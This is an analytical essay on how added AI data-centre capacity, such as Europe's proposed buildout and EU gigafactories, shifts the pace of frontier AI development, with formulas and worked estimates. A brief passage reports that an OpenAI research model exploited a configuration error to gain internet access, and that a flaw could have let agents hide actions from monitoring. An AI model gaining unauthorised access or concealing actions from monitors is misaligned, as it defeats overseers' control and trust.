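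Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting, so the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

The newest figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and perhaps 7% to free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, serving had taken up to 44%. OpenAI's R&D share, by contrast, fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. An analyst who needs a single R&D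 share for a leading laboratory could use anything from a half to two-thirds.

Nobody outside the AI labs knows how much of this compute runs AI agents that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from negligible to very large.

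Reinforcement learning is equally hard to separate out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes gains that come increasingly from work after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Both need chips, but the longer computation needs them every time somebody uses the model, so part of what looks like inference capacity also makes the product more capable.

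### Who holds the capacity

An extra gigawatt of AI capacity adds more to frontier development if it goes to a leading laboratory than if it goes to an ordinary business. Suppose the world has 30 GW of AI capacity and uses a fifth of it, or 6 GW, to develop frontier models. If a laboratory gets another 1 GW and uses half of it for R&D, development compute rises by 8%. If the new gigawatt is divided among users in the same proportions as existing capacity, development compute rises by 3%. If a bank uses all of it for customer service, development compute does not directly increase.

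A new data centre's first tenant doesn't settle whether it speeds up AI progress, because capacity changes hands. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The deal didn't change the world's total computing capacity, but it moved a large block of chips to a developer whose demand was growing faster. Similarly, if a new site in Europe takes ordinary cloud customers away from an American provider, an AI laboratory can rent the capacity they free up.

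The same thing can happen inside one company. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so serving Europeans from a new site in Europe frees chips elsewhere. If Anthropic moved a fifth of its paid serving to new sites, it would free about 5% of its existing compute. If all of that went to training, research and internal use, the compute for those uses would grow by about 8%.

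It probably wouldn't all go there. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, and in the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so it has a strong reason to use the freed chips to serve more of them. In that case, the extra revenue would speed up progress later.

Investors used to pay for most of the chips, so a laboratory's revenue had little effect on how many it could buy. That effect is growing. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030, against $856 billion of spending on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Those projections are for investors and may be optimistic. There is also a delay, because Anthropic buys capacity 12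 to 18 months ahead, so revenue from a site that opens in 2028 pays for chips in 2029 or 2030. And while chips are scarce, much of the extra revenue lets a laboratory outbid other buyers without adding to the world's supply.

### Turning capacity into a time shift

Suppose the world's capacity is K today and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is K × gᵗ. If a buildout raises capacity by a lasting fraction x, it is K × (1 + x) × gᵗ. The world with the buildout reaches every level of capacity earlier, by the time that ordinary growth would need to add the same fraction x. That time, Δ, satisfies g^Δ = 1 + x, so

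**Δ = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)**,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 1% increase, this gives about 5 days when capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, and about 16 days when it grows 1.25-fold. These are the growth rates in gigawatts that Europe 2031 expects for now and for 2031. The shift is longer when growth is slow, because the world would otherwise have waited longer for the same 1%.

Both figures are too high for our purpose because they are based on growth in gigawatts, and computing power grows faster than that. It grows about 3.1-fold a year now and 1.75-fold a year at the end of the forecast, which reduces the shifts to 3.2 and 6.5 days.

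The lead from a fixed amount of extra capacity shrinks as the world's total grows. At today's growth rate, an extra 3 GW puts the world about a month ahead when the total is 30 GW, but only six or seven days ahead when it is 300 GW, and less if the site still runs its original chips. To keep the world a month ahead, a region's capacity has to grow as fast as the world's.

Finally, x should be the percentage increase in the compute that develops AI, which can differ from the increase in total capacity.

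### How algorithmic progress shortens the shift

The formula so far gives the date when the world reaches a given level of computing power. To find when it reaches a given level of AI capability, we also have to include algorithmic progress. Researchers usually do this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

If methods improve by a factor a each year, whatever happens to the chips, effective compute grows by g × a. The extra chips still raise it by only x, so

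Δ = ln(1 + x) / (ln g + ln a).

At today's growth in computing power, the time saved by 1% more compute falls from 3.2 days to 1.6 when a = 3. A given number of extra chips saves less time when methods improve faster on their own.

Estimates of the yearly rate of progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2024 estimate of 3x a year for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) and a 2026 estimate of 10x a year for all stages of training. As a narrower measure, they report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

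Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different method and estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. They start from the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR of how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. They subtract the part of its growth that larger training runs explain and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Their estimate is close to the older one of 3x, but the confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x a year, so the match offers little reassurance.

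Nearly all these numbers are remainders of this kind, so they include any error in the estimates of training compute. Developers have published very little about training compute since 2024.

Researchers also dispute whether algorithmic progress can be independent of compute at all. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining methods had improved by 2.5x a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5x at small scale. Many improvements seem to help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme case, a better method gives no benefit until the developer has enough chips to use it. If improvements depend on scale in this way, counting algorithmic progress as a separate source of growth understates what chips contribute.

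But another possible explanation for the finding is that developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. If chips had stopped coming, they might have looked for other methods and found them. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using past data, because compute never stopped growing.

### What happens if better methods need more chips

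Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final runs, and much of that work consisted of looking for better methods. So the assumption that methods improve at the same rate whatever happens to the chips is probably wrong. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. They use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

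dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

After an adjustment period expected to take months, 1% more compute for experiments (E) raises the efficiency of AI methods (A) by λ/β percent, where λ describes how much running more experiments helps and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

So 1% more compute of every kind raises effective compute by (1 + λ/β) percent. The yearly growth of effective compute contains the same factor, since it also comes from chips, so the factor cancels and the shift is again ln(1 + x)/ln(g). Because the extra chips now help through both larger runs and better methods, the shift is 3.2 days instead of 1.6.

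The true figure may lie in between, because progress also depends on researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues treat human labour as two-thirds of the research input, with λ/β at 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. With those values, the shift is 2.7 days. If staff double or triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues report across frontier laboratories, the shift is a little over two days.

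| What drives algorithmic progress | Shift from 1% more compute, at today's growth (3.1x) | At the growth forecast for 2031 (1.75x) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3.2 days | 6.5 days |
| Compute and human researchers | 2.7 days | 4.6 days |
| Neither: 3x a year regardless | 1.6 days | 2.2 days |
| Neither: 10x a year regardless | 1.1 days | 1.3 days |

For 10% more compute, each figure is a little under ten times as large. The assumption about algorithms changes the answer by a factor of about three now and about five in 2031, when hardware is growing slowly and better algorithms would otherwise account for most of the progress.

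### Task horizons and slower compute growth

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while R&D compute grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues' main result is that, if compute drives both training and research, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Including human researchers in the calculation changes the reduction from 50% to 45%.

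They tested one part of the model, the claim that a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at every scale. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because the models within each family differ in size but not in method. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. The slope is about 0.45, so 10% more training compute lengthens the horizon by 4 to 5%. If better methods from extra experiments are included, the gain is closer to 9%.

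This is decent evidence about training runs, but it doesn't test the model's starting assumption that experiments limit research. The test covers only two families, and the gains seem to flatten slightly for the largest models.

Under OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply slower growth from about 2028, the model projects that an AI system able to do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening is real, delays get longer, and a week-long horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

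I would not rely on the dates given for the slowdown. The plans came from a September 2025 article with a $350 billion computing cost in its headline, and a year later OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion by 2030. The slowdown may therefore come later than assumed, or be milder.

Extra computing capacity saves the most time when growth is slow. A buildout that adds 10% to capacity saves a few weeks in a year of fast growth, but it saves longer in a slowdown because each further step in capability takes longer to reach.

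### Can researchers substitute for chips?

A new data centre would matter less if a laboratory could make up for missing compute with more or cleverer researchers. This might be possible, since a good researcher can design smaller experiments or drop bad ideas early. The opposing view is that even the cleverest researchers eventually need to test their ideas at close to full scale.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute can replace staff, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in that decade, so they looked at how strongly the laboratories shifted from staff to compute. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative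 to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means the two inputs can largely replace each other, while one near zero means a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions.

The first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers are good substitutes. The second model measures research compute by the number of experiments it can run at the scale of the newest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so cheaper chips no longer make experiments cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that compute and researchers can barely substitute for each other. The same data supports either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

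Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of their inputs are guesses. The weakest input is research compute, which they set at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This weakens the second model most. With the ratio fixed, the number of frontier-scale experiments is constant by assumption, so once the regression controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in the number of employees. I therefore don't think the second model's estimate near zero is strong evidence that researchers can't replace chips. The first model's estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but if that model were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate.

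*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and identifies the same open question of whether experiments must grow as frontier training runs do. An experiment could help answer it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much compute and labour teams get, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the chips or twice the staff.

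### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can help to find better methods, which lead to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or staff. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- how fast methods improve relative to the growth of research effort;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
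- how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve.

They estimate the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year. They take the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so 10% more training compute adds 0.6 points, less than the one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

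Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start of that period, their productivity rose about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2 to 4% per point.

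The threshold is uncertain. If methods improve 10x a year, as in the 2026 estimate, the first number is about 2 instead of 1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the survey result. But the 100-fold rise in coding inference suggests that research effort now grows much faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold. The effect of each point is also expected to increase, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence about 2028.

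Below the threshold, the loop has little effect on the time shift, because it amplifies growth from all other sources as much as it amplifies the effect of extra chips. Once the effect has fully built up, the world is still ahead by about the same number of days as it would be without the loop, although each day is worth more capability.

The shift lengthens when AI agents take over work from human researchers. The agents run on chips, so research that used to depend partly on hiring then depends almost entirely on compute. This moves the answer from the second row of the table to the first. The effect is limited as long as some tasks need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. More chips then help less and less until AI can do the remaining human tasks.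 The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it doesn't estimate what extra chips would add to training and experiments.

Above the threshold, the simple formula no longer applies, because capability would keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose this acceleration took two years to reach a very advanced level, and research speed were proportional to compute. With 1% more chips, it would take about 1% less time, a saving of about 7 days. If it took six months, the saving would be less than 2 days. A faster acceleration makes the saving smaller, but a developer two days ahead could then have a much better model than its rivals.

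### Progress without more chips

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used less compute than that of the older GPT-4.5. This is good evidence against judging progress by the size of final runs, but it does little to show that OpenAI could have managed with less computing capacity. OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period, and developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

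Some efficiency gains replace chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. For that training run, this had the same effect as adding 1% more capacity, without needing a site, grid connection or wafers. Efficiency gains in inference similarly free capacity for other work.

Comparisons between companies also suggest a weaker link between computing capacity and AI progress. At the end of 2025, Meta's frontier laboratory had about 1.0 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to median estimates, yet Meta was still trying to catch up in frontier AI. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic but appeared to trail it in coding agents in May 2026. The estimates have wide ranges, but differences in staff, data and priorities can apparently outweigh a moderate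 difference in chips.

Companies that follow the AI frontier need far less compute than those that lead it. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, under 3% of what OpenAI spent in 2024, and released competitive models partly by learning from others. Anthropic accuses it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use as training data. A region whose compute goes to companies like MiniMax may gain useful local models without speeding up progress at the frontier.

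Security problems slowed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and more chips could not have helped much. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

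At today's growth, bringing progress forward by eleven days would take a lasting increase of 3.5% in development compute if compute drives algorithmic progress, or 7% if methods improve threefold a year regardless. Comparing the eleven-day stoppage with these increases exaggerates the loss, because only one company stopped and its staff could keep preparing the next runs. But a laboratory that can't safely run the models it has gains little from a larger data centre. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If stronger models make such problems more common, securing a laboratory's systems could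 delay new models more than a shortage of chips does.

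## Worked estimate: raising Europe's share to 15 percent

Europe 2031 gives enough numbers to work through the whole method. Eight authors published it in June 2026: Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada, Lily Stelling, Philip Fox, Alex Petropoulos, Michiel Bakker and Tom Chivers. Most of it is fiction. In the last scene, the US vice president tells European leaders to give up control of ASML or lose access to American compute (Schaefer 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). An epilogue hints at a future in which Europe built far more compute at home.

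The accompanying forecast covers both scenarios. In the default scenario, Europe's share of world capacity rises to 8% in 2028, then falls to 5.6% in 2031, or almost 21 GW of 373 GW. France would have 37% of the European capacity, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The forecast adds up announced AI data centres of 10 MW or more and assumes that companies will build most of them. Some announced sites will fail and others are not public yet, but these errors should partly cancel.

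In the epilogue of Europe 2031, Europe aims for 15% of the world total, which is about 56 GW, or 35 GW more than on the default path. It would then move towards 25%, roughly its share of the world economy. Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity to open in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe had decided in 2026, because large data centres take years to build. It calls for special economic zones, much faster permits, a supportive energy policy, and public and private investment on a wartime scale. American cloud companies would be partners in the construction.

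### Which regions would lose capacity

Petropoulos and co-authors think the world total is probably fixed, in which case Europe's gain has to come from other regions. They expect the American share to fall by around 9 percentage points and the Chinese share by around 1.5. The rest of the world would lose slightly, because some chips meant for countries like the UAE and Saudi Arabia would go to Europe.

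The gains and losses don't quite match. Europe gains 9.4 points, but the United States and China alone lose 10.5. In gigawatts, other regions lose at least 39 GW while Europe gains 35 GW. Rounding could explain most of the gap, especially if Europe's gain was measured from its current 5%, which would make it 10 points. An error of 4 GW is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

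Regional shares always add up to 100%, so one region's gain in percentage points equals the others' combined loss however much the world builds. So even if the changes balanced exactly, they wouldn't show that the world total is fixed. If 70% of the 35 GW were additional, the world total would be 397.5 GW and Europe's share would be only 14.1%. Europe would need to add about 39 GW, instead of 35 GW, to reach 15%.

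### Three estimates

The authors expect world capacity to be growing 1.25-fold a year by 2031. The table applies the time-shift formula to three possible additional shares. The last two columns include the corrections for faster growth in computing power (1.75-fold a year) and for algorithmic progress.

| Additional share | World gains | Increase on 373 GW | Shift at 1.25x growth in gigawatts | Shift at 1.75x growth in computing power | Same, if methods also improve 3x a year regardless |
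|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 GW | 0.9% | 15 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 30% | 10.5 GW | 2.8% | 45 days | 18 days | 6 days |
| 70% | 24.5 GW | 6.6% | 104 days | 41 days | 14 days |

If the paper's claim about the world total is correct, every entry in the table is zero. The 45 days in the middle row come from ln(1.028) ÷ ln(1.25) = 0.124 years. They are based on growth in gigawatts, so they overstate the effect on AI. Eighteen days is a better estimate if extra compute also leads to better methods, and six days if it doesn't. None of the figures includes feedback from AI speeding up AI research, and all assume that the new capacity serves the same mix of uses as the old.

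The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If capacity were still growing 2.2-fold a year in gigawatts, as it is now, the 45 days would shrink to 13. The true figure would be even less than 13 days, because faster growth would also raise the world total by 2031, making 10.5 GW a smaller share of it.

There isn't much evidence for growth as slow as 1.25-fold. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast started from an estimate of 300 GW in 2030 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It then extended that estimate by one year with a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling, to get 373 GW. The slow growth in the final year therefore comes partly from the choice of curve. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project had expected 435 GW by 2030.

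The shift would also be close to zero until 2030, when the first large sites open. If the world's extra capacity then stayed at 10.5 GW while total capacity kept growing by 25 percent a year, the shift would fall from 45 days to 36 after a year.

### What each estimate requires

An additional share of 10% requires chips to be the main limit in 2030 and 2031, as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects. Developers in other regions would also need to find power for the chips that Europe takes. American developers have shown they can find power without the grid. Grimm's *Compute für alle* describes a project in Utah that ordered 700 gas engines, enough for 1.75 GW, when large turbines were sold out for years.

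A share of 30% could come about in two ways. Sites outside Europe could become harder to find, so that without the European sites some chips would have to wait for power. Or Europe could pay for chips as well as sites, and commit to the orders early enough for manufacturers to expand. A memory maker would probably need those orders by 2027 to have a new plant running by 2030, and Europe isn't close to placing them.

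For 70% of Europe's new capacity to be additional, there would have to be a serious power shortage in the United States, which conflicts with the forecast's default path. On that path, the United States has a bit less than 70% of the world's capacity in 2031, or about 255 GW, so the forecast already assumes that American developers find enough power. If they instead fell a tenth short, the world would have about 348 GW without the European buildout, and chips for another 25 GW would have nowhere to run. If Europe then opened 35 GW of sites, those chips would go there, and 25 ÷ 35, or 71%, of the new capacity would be additional.

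A shortfall of a tenth is plausible, since Qu and colleagues project that 10 to 15% of the world's data centres will lack a connection in 2030. But Europe would have to connect 35 GW in the same two years that the United States failed to connect 25 GW. The first few gigawatts might well use idle chips, but the last few would more likely take chips from sites that were ready for them.

Time to power also affects the estimate, though the direction is uncertain, according to the paper's footnote. In the 10% case, the world gains 17.5 gigawatt-years over five years, and a six-month delay to the other 31.5 GW would cancel almost 16 gigawatt-years of that gain.

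### Whether Europe can open the sites in time

European sites are slow to develop today. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal Juijn co-wrote for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a European Commission estimate that data-centre permits often take more than 48 months. At that pace, a developer who applied at the start of 2027 would get them in 2031 and would still have to build. By contrast, xAI reportedly got its first Colossus data centre running in about four months, partly because it bought an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits.

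In a special compute zone, a developer would deal with one office and get a decision within 180 days. If regulators didn't respond by then, construction could begin. The government would assess environmental effects for the whole area beforehand and publish the noise, water and energy conditions that every project would have to meet. The think tank recommends using old coal plant sites because they often have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 MW, and a new connection of that size can take years.

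Each zone would start with at least 200 MW and could grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW. To host the extra 35 GW, Europe would need 35 zones of 1,000 MW or 175 zones of 200 MW. The number of suitable coal plants may then limit the buildout.

The nearest official equivalent is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, developers should be able to get all their permits in under 18 months by 2030, or in 12 months inside "acceleration zones". Member states would have to set up the zones within six months after the Act enters into force.

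The Act is not yet law. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft report on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date for a committee vote and April for a vote of the full Parliament. The Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a text, and Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that adoption is planned for the last quarter of 2027.

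If there are no delays, member states will have zones by the middle of 2028, and the first developers will have permits by the middle of 2029. With one to two years of construction, their data centres will open between mid-2030 and mid-2031. The first projects in the zones could therefore meet Europe 2031's target date, but there is no time for a second round. Companies had already announced some of those first projects, so they count toward the default 21 GW, not the extra 35 GW.

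The Act is also less ambitious than Europe 2031. It aims to triple EU data-centre capacity within five to seven years, with about €200 billion of mostly private investment. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* puts the expected increase at from roughly 10 GW to 35 GW by 2030. That covers data centres of every kind, while Europe 2031 calls for 56 GW for AI alone. Europe 2031 also includes Norway and Britain, but that can't account for most of the gap.

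Faster permits don't bring electricity to a site. Projects can wait up to four years for a grid connection, according to El Español's *Menos burocracia y más centros de datos* (2026). Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy* reports Solier's view that Europe's problem is connecting projects to the grid as well as generating the power. He wants officials to rank projects by what they contribute, not only by application date. This would help the best projects but wouldn't expand the grid.

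National rules are moving in different directions. A new Spanish decree requires data centres to match 80% of their consumption with renewable power, hour by hour. The industry warns that Spain could lose 90% of committed investment, about €67 billion. The industry opposes the rule and so has reason to exaggerate the damage, but Spain matters here because the paper names Iberia as one of the best places to build. It also names Norway, where politicians are considering licences for data centres and auctions for grid access, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026).

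In a critique of Europe 2031 on her Substack newsletter, Frederike Kaltheuner doubts that Europe could build on this scale at all. She calculates that 55 GW running continuously would use about 480 TWh of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Europe would have to build nearly all of the capacity in five years, while its energy prices are high and it is already missing its climate targets. Actual consumption would be somewhat lower, since data centres don't always run at full load, but the grid would still have to supply the peak.

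Her doubts seem justified for 2031. The fastest official schedule produces its first sites only about a year before the deadline, and the Act's target for all data centres is 21 GW less than the paper proposes for AI. If Europe built half of the extra 35 GW and 30% of that was additional, the world would gain about 5 GW and the uncorrected shift would fall from 45 days to 23.

### Public money and the gigafactories

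The European Union's main plan for publicly funded AI compute is the AI gigafactories, large computing centres that companies and public bodies would build together. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* gives the planned size of each centre as more than 100,000 advanced processors. At 2 kW per processor, including cooling and networking, seven such centres would need about 1.4 GW. That is 4% of the extra capacity in Europe 2031 and less than the single project in Utah.

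The Commission opened the call for up to seven projects on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hopes to raise at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that the public contribution was originally going to be €20 billion.

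Only a small part of this money is certain. The EU itself would contribute €5 billion if all seven projects got the maximum. The first phase accounts for €1 billion of that, which matches the amount Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not agreed on yet.

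Bidders have been slow to come forward. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. Larger projects now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Medium-sized projects have until 4 February 2027. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several groups preparing bids, including one led by Telefónica and one that includes Orange, but adds that Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics.

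Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays anonymous interviews from another outlet, suggests why. Few European companies want to rent capacity to train their own models. Public funding covers only 34% of the chip costs, and operators have to pay for the buildings, staff and electricity themselves. The rules also require an even split between training and inference, while the experts interviewed put demand at about 30% training and 70% inference.

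The awards should follow in the first half of 2027. Operators have up to 18 months after signing the contract to start operating the sites. The first gigafactories could therefore open in late 2028 or 2029, earlier than most of the capacity in Europe 2031.

The EU's AI gigafactories would probably add little to the world's total computing capacity, unless private demand for chips collapses before they are built. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand, since public bodies support the projects by buying computing time. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the projects get hardware, but in a shortage these can only put Europe ahead of other buyers.

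The Commission expects each gigafactory to need at least €4 to 5 billion, or €20 to 25 billion per gigawatt at the planned size. The full proposal of 35 GW would therefore cost roughly €700 to 875 billion. Public money on the scale of the gigafactories would pay for about 1% of that, so the buildout depends almost entirely on whether private companies want to build in Europe.

### Training or inference

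Most of the new European capacity would probably run finished models. Kaltheuner points out that Europe 2031 plans for this and that the models would be mainly American. Grimm, in *Building liberal compute*, argues that strict data laws and copyright rules make training in Europe difficult. He adds that companies currently serve many European users from the United States, because frontier models are slow enough that the extra distance doesn't matter. This could change as more people talk to AI systems by voice and expect an immediate reply.

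If the new sites take over work that American data centres do now, the percentages in the table can still apply to development, because the laboratories can use the freed chips.

The result can be very different if the sites serve customers who would otherwise have had no AI service. In the 30% case, Europe takes 24.5 GW of chips that would have run elsewhere. If a fifth of that capacity would have been used to develop frontier models, the laboratories lose 4.9 GW, or 6.6% of their development compute. Calculated in the same way as the 45 days, this loss would set frontier development back by more than three months.

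That case is extreme, because when chips become more expensive, the buyers who drop out are probably those who value them least, and the leading laboratories can pay more than almost anyone. But a European buildout that serves new customers could plausibly slow frontier development a little, even while adding to the world's total compute. The gigafactories come closest to this kind of buildout, because they are for start-ups, universities and public authorities, few of which would otherwise have rented capacity from OpenAI or Anthropic.

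### The disputes over the proposal

Kaltheuner accepts the proposal's premise that chip supply is close to its limit, but uses it to argue against the proposal. She writes that "every gigawatt built in Europe is one not built in Virginia" or the Gulf, so Europe has to outbid those regions. Because Europe starts behind them on electricity costs, grid access and permits, she expects American cloud companies to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power. The proposal also asks Europe to form a coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, which would compete with Europe for the same chips.

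Her argument is strongest if the supply of chips is fixed. In that case, subsidies produce no extra chips, and competing regions bid up the price until much of the money goes to chipmakers and cloud companies. Barczentewicz's *Build, don't block* describes any European buyer as a price-taker in this market. Customers are renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years ago, some until 2028, although the chip is two generations old.

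Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, argues that the proposal assumes either that more data centres in the EU won't speed up AI, or that faster AI isn't a risk worth fighting. A commenter replied that the scenario deliberately covers only how Europe keeps its ability to act. Weiler answered that a massive buildout also bears on other questions, because it "might accelerate frontier AI development" and give American AI companies more power.

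It is hard to hold both objections at full strength. If chips are as scarce as Kaltheuner thinks, the buildout is expensive for Europe but barely speeds up AI. If manufacturers produce enough extra chips to speed up AI noticeably, Europe doesn't have to take all of its capacity from other regions, and the bidding war is milder. Weiler doesn't estimate the acceleration. Based on the figures above, and after correcting for growth in computing power, it would be between zero and about six weeks, probably near the lower end.

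Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told a conference in June that Europe shouldn't copy the American approach of hyperscalers and "huge, autonomous models", because of the safety consequences. His objection is to the kind of AI industry Europe would support, so it could be right even if the buildout added no compute. The authors believe a stronger Europe would make AI safer.

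Zach Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, thinks spending public money with American partners would give Europe "a false sense of security". Juijn defends the partnerships, saying few European firms can build at this scale. He says that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they were in Europe.

Meyers would prefer Europe to build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. This approach may well give Europe more bargaining power, but it would probably speed up AI more than data centres would. In the illustrative market where chips are scarce, 80% of new chip production is additional, compared with 10% of new data-centre sites.

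## Worked estimate: the Gulf's gigawatt campuses

The Gulf states have a different mix of inputs from Europe. Their governments can approve sites and order power stations quickly and have oil money to spend, but they need American permission for the chips. The two largest projects are a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the data centres of Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, both countries have also had to consider the threat of drone attacks.

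### Announced, licensed and built

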